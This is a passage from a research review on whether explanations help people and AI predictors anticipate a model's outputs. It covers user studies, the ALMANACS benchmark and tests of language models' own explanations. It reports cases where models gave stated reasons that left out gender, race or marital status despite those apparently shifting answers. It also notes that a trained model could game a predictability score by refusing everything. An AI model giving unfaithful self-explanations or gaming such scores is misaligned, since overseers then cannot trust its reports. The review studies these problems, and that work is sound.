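Baselines differ a lot between these tasks. Without examples, participants in the 2020 experiments had almost no information to base their answers on, because they didn't know which unit the question was about. An increase in accuracy from about 50 to 92 percent is an NSG of roughly 0.84.

A similar group of researchers asked a harder question in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They tested whether people understand which part of an image causes a unit to activate. They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and asked participants which version activated the unit more strongly. Each type of example had 50 participants. Accuracy was 67 percent with synthetic images and about the same with real photographs, but it was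 60 percent with no examples at all. People can guess, for instance, that a square over the main object will matter more than one over the sky. The gain of 7 points is an NSG of about 0.18. Synthetic images had no advantage over photographs, although this kind of question was supposed to suit them best.

Prior knowledge can also leave an explanation with little to add. Most people can tell a husky from a wolf, so on ordinary images they would predict a good classifier well just by naming the animal. Colin and colleagues, like Hase and Bansal, therefore chose test images so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, and participants had to predict its answer rather than name the animal. Gains measured this way apply to a model that often makes mistakes, and they may overstate how much the same heat maps would help people predict one that rarely does.

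### Whether the explanation is still there

Experiments differ in whether participants can see the explanations while they predict or have to remember them. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 explained examples, and some complained that this was difficult. In the counterfactual test, the explanation was on the screen. The Prototype method gained nearly 10 points of accuracy in the counterfactual test and lost almost 3 in the forward test, though the margins of error overlap.

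*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared explanation formats with 340 participants and over 27,600 trials. The target models were small neural networks that sorted wines and mushrooms into two types. Some participants saw a list of weights, one for each attribute, and others saw a decision tree of if-then rules or a mixture of both. Participants predicted less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them on the screen, but this was not true of weights. Weights helped more for the wines, where each attribute pushes the output steadily in one direction, and rules helped more for the mushrooms, where the pattern is less regular. Such differences may partly explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether weights or rules are easier to use.

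Participants also did worse when they had to change one attribute to flip the output than when they had to predict the output. The flipping task is the original form of counterfactual simulation. It requires working backwards from the desired output, so its results are not interchangeable with those of Hase and Bansal's easier version.

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, found that explanations may help people only while they can see them. Their 236 participants estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. One group saw no explanations, and another saw how important each attribute was. A third saw a single changed version of the house that would have received a different prediction, and a fourth saw ranges of values that would have changed the prediction. While the AI's prediction and the explanation were on the screen, people who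 saw ranges estimated the true price better than people with no explanation. When participants then had to predict the AI's output for new houses without seeing either, the groups did not differ significantly. Röber and colleagues count the first result as better understanding of the model, but only the second task measured how well people could predict its output.

Hiding the explanation prevents leakage, but the test then partly measures memory. In 2021, Colin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by letting participants look back at the training examples while they predicted. Baer and colleagues left the heat maps visible but placed the hidden shape at random, so the position of the highlighting did not reveal the answer. Their design is cleaner, but it needs artificial data.

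### Learning during the study

People get better at predicting a model just by watching it. In the leaf task, the group without heat maps improved from 70 percent in the first round to 79 percent in the third.

Colin and colleagues thought that such practice could have biased the results of Hase and Bansal, whose participants always predicted without explanations first. The concern is fair, but it mostly supports Hase and Bansal's conclusion, because practice would have made the gains from explanations look larger and they were still small. The participants also saw no new examples between the two rounds, which limits how much they could have learned. Most of the later studies avoid the problem by using separate groups, but this requires more people because participants differ a lot in ability.

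Learning can also depend on the explanation. In Baer and colleagues' study, the average accuracy of the group with fully correct heat maps was distinguishable from guessing by the seventh practice chart. The other three groups did not reach that point in 20 charts, despite getting the same feedback. A longer practice phase might have narrowed or widened the gap, and a 12-minute study can't show what someone would learn from using a model every day.

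### Explanations that seem better than they are

Asking people whether an explanation is good would be much easier than testing their predictions. Hase and Bansal had participants rate each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite received the highest ratings on both datasets. On the income records, Composite averaged 5.1 but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Higher ratings also didn't reliably go with better predictions. On the reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. That range includes both zero and a useful relationship, so the study doesn't prove that ratings are worthless.

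Later studies strengthen the case against ratings. Among Baer and colleagues' participants, 59 percent of those with fully correct heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37 percent of those with the worst heat maps, who performed barely better than chance. Ratings correlated weakly to moderately with accuracy when the heat maps were fully correct, and mostly not at all otherwise. A person's own sense of understanding is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation is bad. Colin and colleagues found something similar in 2026 when they asked people to describe features in words. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a widely used image model, but their descriptions agreed with one another least for that model, which also scored lowest on the clicking test.

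People who can predict a model don't necessarily use it well, either. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants in total. The model estimated the prices of New York apartments from either two attributes or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its estimates. The two versions gave the same estimates for ordinary apartments, so any difference in participants' behavior had to come from how the model was presented.

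People who saw the two-attribute formula were the best at predicting the model's estimates, and people who saw the eight-attribute formula were the worst. Participants also estimated each price themselves. The estimates of those who saw the two-attribute formula were no closer to the model's than the estimates of those who saw only the eight-attribute model's output, although both groups would have been more accurate if they had followed the model.

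Seeing the formula was a disadvantage when the model made a mistake. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants who saw the formula could have spotted this, but they corrected the price less than those who didn't see it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. In their last experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage almost vanished.

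## Can an AI model stand in for the person making the predictions?

Experiments with people, such as Hase and Bansal's, are often too small to distinguish useful explanations from useless ones. A model can learn from thousands of examples and make far more predictions than a person can, so several research groups have used models as the predictors instead.

Using a model instead of people saves a lot of money. For *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) hired ten people for a week at $320 each to answer 1,848 prompts, or about $1.70 per prompt. Having people answer every test question under every condition would have taken 90,000 prompts and cost around $156,000. A developer would have had to pay again to retest a method after adjusting it. Some jobs are too big for people at any realistic price, such as checking OpenAI's descriptions of every neuron in a version of GPT-2.

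Models also allow cleaner comparisons. A prompted model can answer the same question with and without an explanation, and nothing carries over between attempts, so there is no practice effect to correct for. Other researchers can repeat the test exactly, as long as the same version of the model remains available.

The drawback of using a model is that the test no longer measures what an explanation does for a human reader. A loan officer may skip half of a long explanation, misread an importance score or trust common sense over the stated reason. Those failings matter if the explanation is meant for loan officers, and a model will have different ones.

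### Explanations in training but not in the test

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) trained a predictor to imitate a target model and gave it explanations only during training. Similarly, a trainee at the bank could study old applications with the loan model's decisions and explanations, then predict its decisions on new applications without seeing explanations. This design blocks leakage because the predictor has no explanation to copy the answer from during testing.

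The target was a language model that labeled film reviews as positive or negative. Seven attribution methods each highlighted the 10 percent of words with the highest scores. The predictors were also neural networks. Training rewarded some of them for concentrating their attention (the weights that control how much each word contributes) on the highlighted words. Others learned to mark those words while learning to predict the label.

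To check that an explanation could not score well just by leaking the target's output, Pruthi and colleagues invented a trivial one that highlights the first tenth of a review if the output is positive and the next tenth if it is negative. One predictor, trained on 2,000 reviews without explanations, matched the target on 92.6 percent of new reviews. Training with the trivial explanations lowered this to 88.3 percent. Training with highlights taken from the target's own attention raised it from 92.6 to 95.2 percent, an NSG of 0.35. LIME's highlights made no difference.

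Some gains depended little on which words were highlighted. An older type of network, trained on 4,000 reviews, scored 71.1 percent without explanations and 78.1 percent with the attention highlights, but it also scored 77.4 percent with the trivial highlights and 75.8 percent with random ones. Having to mark words at all apparently helped this network learn, although the benefit of random highlights shrank to about one point with 8,000 reviews.

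The gain also depends on how many examples the predictor gets. On a question-answering task, explanations raised the score by 7.9 points with 250 training examples and by 2.9 points with 4,000. With 16,000 examples, they no longer helped. A predictor that sees enough of the target's answers can work out the pattern without explanations.

Pruthi and colleagues then ran a similar test on 30 crowdworkers, who read 40 reviews with explanations and predicted the target's output on 20 without. Average accuracy was 69 percent for people who had seen the attention highlights, 68 percent for LIME and 75 percent for random words. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the groups were too small to rule out a real benefit. But the results give no evidence that the highlights that worked best for trained networks also work for people. Networks use highlights very differently from human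 readers, because they can adjust their weights over thousands of highlighted reviews.

### Screening explanations before a user study

Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), proposed a more modest role for the model, which they call simulated evaluation, or SimEval. They train a small network on the same information that participants in a planned study would see, including the explanations, and measure its accuracy on new cases. If the network fails with a type of explanation even after training on 1,000 examples, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and researchers can drop it before paying participants to read it. If the network succeeds, the information is there, but people may still be unable to use it.

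They compared networks with crowdworkers on two tasks, with 20 people for each kind of explanation. The first task was to predict whether raising one attribute of a case would raise the target's output. The second was to determine whether the target's training data contained a particular fault, in which the average age of 38 had replaced the real age of some high earners. SHAP, like LIME, gives each attribute an importance score. A GAM is a model whose output is a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, so those contributions serve as its explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

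| Explanation | Effect of an attribute: network | Effect of an attribute: people | Data fault: network | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 | 100 | 67.4 |
| GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 | 100 | 64.4 |
| None | 60.3 | 48.6 | 67.3 | 40.7 |

The networks correctly identified LIME as the best method for the first task and SHAP and GAM as the best for the second. This is useful to know before a study, especially because the best method for one task barely helped with the other. But people scored about 30 points lower than the networks even with the best explanations. On the data fault, a network with LIME was right three times in four, while people with LIME did no better than guessing, so the network must have used a signal that people could not read. Chen, Johnson and colleagues advise researchers to act only on large differences between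 networks and not to treat a network's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy.

They also compared their networks with Hase and Bansal's students on the income records. After 16 examples, a network scored 94.2 percent with LIME, 89.2 with Anchor and 82.3 with no explanation. The students' scores fell in the same order, at 81.9, 75.8 and 70.7 percent. Differences between the two tests weaken this evidence. The students had to predict without an explanation in front of them, whereas the network received an explanation of each case it was predicting. LIME's explanation also included the output of its own linear approximation, which nearly reveals the answer. With only LIME's weights, the network scored 86.3 percent, not far above the 82.3 it scored with no explanation.

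### ALMANACS

Mills and colleagues designed ALMANACS as a fully automatic benchmark for testing any method of explaining language models. It consists of yes/no questions of judgment, which have no right answer. If the questions had right answers, an explanation could improve predictions without containing anything about the target model. For example, a good calculus textbook would help predict a competent model's answers to calculus questions, because those answers are usually correct.

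The questions cover 12 safety-related topics, such as harmful requests, hiring, moral dilemmas, agreeing with the user, and AI systems seeking power. Each topic has 15 templates with five blanks. In one template, a doctor can save either a group of patients or one individual, and the blanks specify who these people are and what each choice might lead to. Each template yields 500 training questions and 50 test questions. Some phrases appear only in the test questions and are meant to prevent a predictor from doing well just by averaging over familiar cases. GPT-4 wrote thousands of templates, and Mills and colleagues kept the ones on which logistic regression, a simple statistical method, made the least accurate predictions.

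GPT-4 predicted the answers of two target models, flan-alpaca-gpt4-xl with 3 billion parameters and Vicuna with 7 billion. For each test question, it received the ten most similar training questions from the same template, each with the target's probability of answering "yes" and an explanation. It then estimated the probability for the test question, which came without an explanation.

The four explanation methods were these:

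- **Counterfactuals:** a similar question to which the target gave a clearly different answer, with a "yes" probability at least 0.2 higher or lower.
- **Rationalizations:** the target's own written account of why it answered as it did.
- **Attention:** a list of the 25 tokens that received the most attention in the target's last layer.
- **Integrated Gradients:** a list of the 25 tokens with the highest scores from an attribution method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each token along a path from a blank input to the real one.

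The main score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the predicted probability is from the real one. If the target answers "yes" with probability *y* and the predictor estimates *p*, then

KL = *y* × ln(*y* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *y*) × ln((1 − *y*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

A perfect estimate scores 0, and lower is better. If the real probability is 0.80, an estimate of 0.60 scores about 0.09, while an overconfident estimate of 0.99 scores about 0.43, even though 0.99 is slightly closer to 0.80. The score is a proper scoring rule, so a predictor gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. The table gives averages over the 12 topics.

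| Method | Flan-alpaca | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the training answers | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4, no explanations | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, rationalizations | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| GPT-4, Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No explanation method reliably improved GPT-4's predictions. The best single improvement Mills and colleagues point to came from giving GPT-4 counterfactuals to predict flan-alpaca's tendency to agree with users, which lowered the score from 0.19 to 0.15 (lower is better). Four methods, 12 topics and two target models gave 96 comparisons, so a few good results would turn up by chance.

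Nearly all of the apparent harm from rationalizations for Vicuna comes from one topic, questions about the model's awareness of its own situation. With rationalizations, the KL score on that topic rose from 0.12 to 0.27. The average distance between estimated and real probabilities was 0.12 both with and without them, which suggests that a few very confident mistakes raised the KL score.

A null result like this could mean that the explanations were poor or that GPT-4 couldn't use them. To find out, Mills and colleagues built an artificial target that scores each of the five phrases in a question and converts a weighted sum of the scores, with fixed weights, into a probability. GPT-4's KL score was 0.54 without explanations. It fell to 0.30 with a vague but true description of which phrases made "yes" more likely, and to 0.16 with the exact weights. GPT-4 could therefore use a correct explanation,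 at least when the target was this simple.

The explanations of the real targets were often poor. In one attention list, the top tokens included "would", "choose" and a question mark, which don't show how the details of a case affect the answer. The rationalizations were about the case at hand and gave little indication of how the answer would change in another. Flan-alpaca's justification for one answer was that it was "a reasonable and reasonable decision".

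The ten hired people answered a sample of the same prompts, from five topics. Overall, none of the methods clearly helped them, which agrees with the result for GPT-4. But on the hiring questions, people predicted better with rationalizations and with highlighted words, while GPT-4 did equally well without them. GPT-4 was also more accurate than the people on almost every topic. Mills and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is more likely to fail an explanation that helps people than to pass one that doesn't.

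These results are from 2023 and don't settle whether explanations help today. Later experiments use far more capable targets, such as GPT-5.2, whose written reasons are much more coherent than flan-alpaca's. Mayne and colleagues tested such models with five different predictors and found that explanations improved prediction. Better models may not be the only reason. The baseline predictor sees ten of the target's answers to similar questions in ALMANACS but only one in Mayne and colleagues' standard test, which leaves more for an explanation to add.

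### Predictors that are too strong or too weak

Mills and colleagues repeated part of their test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker predictor than GPT-4. On three topics, Vicuna's rationalizations improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's KL score from 0.15 to 0.12, but GPT-4's only from 0.09 to 0.08. Testing only the weaker model would have made the rationalizations seem more helpful. Even with them, GPT-3.5-Turbo predicted worse than GPT-4 did without them. Hong and Roth's weaker predictor also gained more than their stronger one, by a factor of about two.

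A weak predictor can also fail to use a good explanation. Counterfactuals made GPT-3.5-Turbo's predictions worse for both targets. GPT-4 also had trouble when the explanation required arithmetic. In a worked example from the artificial target, it used the weights to reach a sum of −1.24, which corresponds to a "yes" probability of about 0.22, but then dropped the minus sign and answered 0.775. The explanation was correct, but this prediction would have counted against it.

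At the other extreme, a strong predictor may do the target model's task itself and ignore the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports signs of this in experiments where language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifiers were right on half the texts, so always giving the true label would score only 50 percent. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70 percent without seeing any explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. To do that, they must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because many of those texts were ambiguous and misled both models in the same way.

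Explanations then had little left to add, and their quality hardly mattered. For a classifier that guesses professions from short biographies, one method gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for "dentist". Another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against it. Predictors averaged 71.2 percent with each method on the group of professions that included dentists. Telling the predictor outright to simulate the classifier generally lowered its score. The clearest gains came on texts labeled with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the predictor couldn't simply work out the answer. (It remains possible that the explanations contained little useful information in the first place.)

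One remedy is to hide the labels, so that the predictor must choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1" and can't use prior knowledge of, say, dentists. But an explanation can then help just by revealing which label stands for which profession. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* includes a mock explanation that does only this. It beat every real explanation of the same type, even though it contains nothing about how the classifier decides.

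### Comparing scores across papers

Pruthi and colleagues' attention highlights had an NSG of 0.35 with one predictor but only 0.14 with another, which started from a lower baseline, although accuracy rose by about the same amount with both. Because these figures depend on more than the highlights, gains and NSGs from different papers can be compared only if the predictor, the baseline and the number of examples are the same.

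The wording of the prompt also affects scores. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, a revised prompt raised scores significantly for eight of ten prompt types. The ranking of the explanation methods changed much less, with a correlation of 0.87 between old and new.

Rankings are therefore safer to compare than scores, but they also shift when the predictor changes. Pruthi and colleagues measured agreement between rankings from different predictors and training methods with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so roughly three in four pairs were in the same order and the rest were reversed. They recommend averaging over several different predictors. Averaging reduces the effect of any one network's quirks, but it can't correct for abilities that all the networks have and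 people lack.

A result of "no improvement" is especially hard to compare because the explanation may be bad, the predictor may already have been accurate without it, or the predictor may have been unable to use it. The baseline accuracy helps to identify the second case. To detect the third, researchers can include a target whose correct explanation they already know, as Mills and colleagues did. If the predictor doesn't improve with that explanation, its failure to improve with others isn't evidence against them.

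## Do language models' own explanations help others predict them?

Most language models give fluent, sensible reasons for their answers when asked. Chen, Zhong and colleagues found that the reasons people considered more plausible were no better for predicting a model's other answers. Their test had no baseline, but several studies from 2026 include one.

### Eighteen models and seven datasets

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 target models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each target read a short description and answered a two-choice question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon resign, or whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Other questions concerned diabetes, the return of breast cancer, a bank's marketing campaign, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The target also explained its answer and listed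 the factors that had mattered most.

Each of the seven datasets supplied 1,000 pairs of similar inputs. The inputs in a pair differed in at most two attributes in six of the datasets, and in how many people of each kind were in danger in the seventh, which consisted of moral dilemmas. Five AI predictors saw the target's answer to the first input and predicted its answer to the second, with and without the explanation. Knowing the true answers would not have helped them much, since even GPT-5.2 answered correctly only about two thirds of the time.

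Explanations helped with all 18 targets. Average accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and the NSG ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The table shows seven of the targets. Its last column gives the percentage of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Target | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 0.11 | 15.1 |
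| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2 | 81.4 | 0.36 | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8 | 70.1 | 0.18 | 12.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 0.35 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 0.35 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 0.28 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 0.28 | 7.8 |

The smallest models wrote the least helpful explanations. In the Qwen 3 family, the NSG rose with every increase in size, but the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models showed no such trend. Letting a model reason for longer before answering made little difference. Randomness in the targets explains only part of the remaining errors, since the ceilings for Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B (0.78 and 0.91) are far above their scores.

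The targets also rated their confidence in each answer as high, medium or low. For the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models, explanations helped more when the rating was high. With Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised prediction accuracy by about 17 points on high-confidence answers and 9 on medium ones. But across all 18 targets, high-confidence answers were not more likely to be correct. A confidence rating may therefore help in judging how far to trust an explanation, even when it doesn't help in judging the answer.

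The NSG varied widely between datasets. It was 0.43 on the diabetes questions and only 0.06 on the moral dilemmas. Explanations of moral choices worsened predictions of all the Gemma 3 models and the two smallest Qwen models, with an NSG of −0.30 for Gemma 3 12B. Two targets also answered questions designed to reveal social stereotypes, and their NSGs were low too, at 0.09 and 0.03. These results may not mean that models are less honest about ethics, because the datasets differ in many ways besides subject, including how the pairs were made. Mayne and colleagues are reluctant to draw conclusions from the comparison.

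In one of the dilemmas, a car whose brakes have failed can either continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that staying on course is generally preferable to swerving into pedestrians. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve, so the men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and gave a similar reason, and neither model mentioned gender as a factor. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have wrongly predicted that the models would stay on course the second time.

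Each target answered each question only once, so GPT-5.2's choice might have been nearly random instead of depending on gender. Its explanation would still have been misleading, because it gave a firm principle and didn't indicate that the answer could easily have gone the other way.

### Another model's reasons for the same answer

An explanation of a loan refusal could help a predictor just by listing sensible reasons to refuse a loan. To find out how much of the gain comes from this, Mayne and colleagues used their control, which replaces a model's own explanations with ones from other model families. They used the three best or largest models in each family.

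| Target's family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 | 92% |

About nine tenths of the benefit therefore comes from reasons that another competent model would also give. The remaining tenth is statistically distinguishable from zero in every family, but it adds only about one correct prediction per 100. The advantage of a model's own explanations was larger, at 3 to 9 points of NSG, in a separate test that swapped explanations between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

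In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her company. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for less than three years, while Sonnet's emphasized that her pay and position were low for someone of her age and education. In the second version of the case, she had a higher degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when they had that model's own explanation, but not when they had the other model's.

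Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence that a model has privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about its own decisions that an outsider can't get from its inputs and outputs. The Gemma 3 models also had an advantage, although it was the smallest of the five. They don't reason at length before answering, so their advantage can't come from drawing on such reasoning when they explain themselves, as it could for models that do.

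In an online summary of the study, Mayne, Kang and colleagues mention the simpler possibility that models learned some facts about themselves during training, in which case they wouldn't need to observe their own reasoning.

An even more modest interpretation requires no self-knowledge. If Sonnet has learned that underpaid graduates tend to leave, this will affect both its prediction about staff turnover and the reasons it gives. Another model's explanation would fit Sonnet's answers slightly less well because that model has learned slightly different associations. Some prompts also asked for the explanation before the answer, so the target model may have chosen an answer to fit the reasons it had just written.

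The control also doesn't test what an outsider could learn by studying the target. The other model explained its own answer and never saw the target's answers to other questions. A model that had read 50 of Sonnet's predictions about employees might explain the next one at least as well as Sonnet does.

The paper is also unclear about which predictors it used. In the main text, they come from outside both the target's family and the explainer's, but the formula in the appendix excludes only the explainer's family. If the experiment followed the formula, the two conditions used somewhat different predictors. Predictors vary a lot in how much they gain from explanations, so this could affect a difference of two to four points.

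### When all the predictors are wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. They report rates for ten target models: about 15 percent for the smallest Qwen model, 13 percent for the smallest Gemma model, and between 6 and 9 percent for the other eight.

Despite the name, the explanation may not have caused the errors, because the definition doesn't require any of the predictors to have been right without it. Some of these cases may just be hard to predict. Mayne and colleagues don't say how often all five predictors fail without an explanation, which one would need to know to tell the two apart. Predictions of GPT-5.2 were wrong 27.5 percent of the time on average without explanations, so all five predictors could have failed together in anywhere from 0 to 27.5 percent of cases. If that rate was higher than the 7.7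 percent found with explanations, then explanations made such failures rarer.

Randomness in the target model's answers can also make all the predictors wrong at once. The ceiling for Qwen 3 32B implies that about 6 percent of its answers differ from the one it usually gives to the same question. Well-informed predictors would tend to miss these answers together, which could account for most of its 7.4 percent. Gemma 3 27B departs from its usual answer only about 3 percent of the time, so more than half of its 6.2 percent must have another cause.

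Mayne and colleagues also looked at which attributes had changed in these cases. On the income questions, a highly misleading explanation was 1.6 times as likely when the two people differed in education as when they didn't. Differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect. They conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant attributes, rather than hiding social bias.

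In individual cases, a model can still appear to conceal what influenced its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000, mainly because she was a manager. It predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job, age and education did not. The explanation of the first answer discussed the pay gap between men and women but mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because the two women differed in both, the pair doesn't show which one affected the answer.

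### People gain confidence but little accuracy

All the predictors in that study were AI models. Hong and Roth also tested 28 volunteers, mostly frequent users of language models, on GPT-4's answers to StrategyQA questions. The volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted whether GPT-4 would answer the follow-up "yes" or "no". They did this first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

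The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, an NSG of 0.05. With 700 predictions in each condition, a gain of that size could easily be due to chance, and practice could also have contributed. Hong and Roth's conclusion that explanations consistently help people is stronger than these results justify. The volunteers also became more confident, with their average rating rising from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations that make people much more confident but hardly more accurate could do harm if people act on their predictions.

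The volunteers' comments suggest why the gain was so small. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one volunteer inferred that few American students are guaranteed lunch because GPT-4 had mentioned a program that gives free or cheap school lunches to eligible students. Explanations didn't help when the follow-up changed a condition that GPT-4 had not discussed, and sometimes they made predictions worse. One volunteer read that delivering mail is less dangerous than some other jobs, inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

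Hong and Roth's two AI predictors, one weaker and one stronger, seemed to benefit far more than the volunteers. But unlike the volunteers, they could decline to answer, which counted as a wrong answer. In a typical condition, the explanation raised the stronger predictor's overall accuracy from 66.0 to 80.9 percent. The share of questions it answered rose from 77 to 92 percent, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 86.0 to 88.1 percent. If it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to answer, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 78 to 85 percent, about half the original gain.

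Explanations therefore mainly made the AI predictors answer more often. This has some value because the additional answers were usually right, but it isn't comparable with the result for people, who always had to answer. The AI predictors were also poor substitutes for the volunteers, since they made the same yes/no prediction only about 60 percent of the time.

### Written reasons or quoted evidence

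*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) compared written reasons with the results of an attribution method. The targets were three small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, which answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The predictor, GPT-5-mini, had to write the answer the target would give to a second question about the same passage, or state that the target would call the question unanswerable.

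The attribution method removed or changed parts of the passage and measured how the target's answer changed. Hong and Roth put the results into words, for instance by quoting a sentence and saying that the model mainly relied on it. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the percentage of exactly correct predictions, averaged over the three targets and 1,204 pairs of questions.

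| Explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Target's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 21.5 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 13.8 |
| Most influential sentence and word, quoted | 8.6 |
| Target's justification after answering | 3.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 2.1 |
| Most influential word, quoted | −0.3 |

These gains may have little to do with the targets. The prompts that Hong and Roth print for GPT-5-mini contain the questions, the target's answer and the explanation, but not the passage. A quoted sentence could therefore help by supplying facts needed to answer the second question. According to one quoted sentence, the British engineer Arthur Woolf patented an engine in 1805, a year after inventing a way to reduce heating and cooling. A predictor could use this sentence to answer questions about Woolf's nationality or his earlier invention. The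 reworded version leaves out the earlier invention, and such omissions may partly explain why rewording removed most of the benefit.

Quoting a random sentence from the passage raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 4.5 points, while quoting the most influential sentence raised it by 16.9. So the choice of sentence matters, but this could be because the two questions in a pair often concern the same part of the passage. The advantage of quoting also depended on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini, the gain from the most influential sentence fell to 3.9 points, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning was still 17.9.

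Hong and Roth also gave GPT-5-mini step-by-step reasoning from a target model other than the one it was predicting. For each target, the other models' reasoning produced about 90 percent of the gain that the target's own reasoning did. This is close to Mayne and colleagues' result, although the tasks and models were different and Hong and Roth didn't require the other model to have given the same answer as the target.

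In a separate experiment, they trained a small predictor on the targets' answers, with or without explanations, then tested it without any. The predictor could read the passage, so an explanation couldn't help by revealing its contents. Training on step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. Training on attributions made almost no difference or slightly lowered the score. The gains from step-by-step reasoning are better evidence that it contains something useful, but they varied widely between the two targets.

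The evidence does not yet show that step-by-step reasoning is generally the best explanation. Hong and Roth's earlier study found no clear difference between such reasoning and justifications written afterwards. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations addressed to the user were more helpful than the Qwen 3 models' full reasoning. The reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the relevant factors may have been harder to find in the reasoning. In the June study, the reasoning averaged only about 33 words.

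### Longer answers

Most of these tests use questions with two possible answers, but people often ask language models for a paragraph or more of text. Readers can't predict such text word for word, so researchers have to ask them about its content. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for news summaries and medical suggestions in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*. Explanations helped readers predict the summaries but helped less with the medical suggestions.

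They think the test works better for tasks that depend on skill than for tasks that depend on knowledge. If a model explains that its summaries put the main event first and leave out quotations, a reader can use this to predict its summary of any article. An explanation of why it recommended rest for one patient doesn't show what the model has learned about another patient's illness. The question about the weight of a dollar bill had the same problem. Mayne and colleagues regard extending their own measure to free text as an unsolved problem.

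### Training models to be predictable

Ordinary training affects how helpful explanations are. Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of the Olmo 3 models, which their developers publish for each stage of training. The NSG stayed flat or fell while the models learned to predict text from large datasets. It rose during the later stages, which turn a model into an assistant, and reached 0.34 for the final version of the largest model.

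Self-CTRL, a method developed by Pres and colleagues, trains directly for predictability. Given a type of request, such as requests involving discrimination, the target model first describes how it handles them and what it will and won't write. In a separate conversation, it responds to an actual request of that type. Language models then score whether the response fits the description. Reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored outputs more likely, can adjust the descriptions, the responses or both.

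A model could get a perfect score by refusing every request and describing itself that way, or by describing its behavior only as "be safe". Pres and colleagues therefore penalize unnecessary refusals when they train the model's responses. They also discourage vague descriptions by using judges with different ethical outlooks, who are likely to disagree about what "safe" allows.

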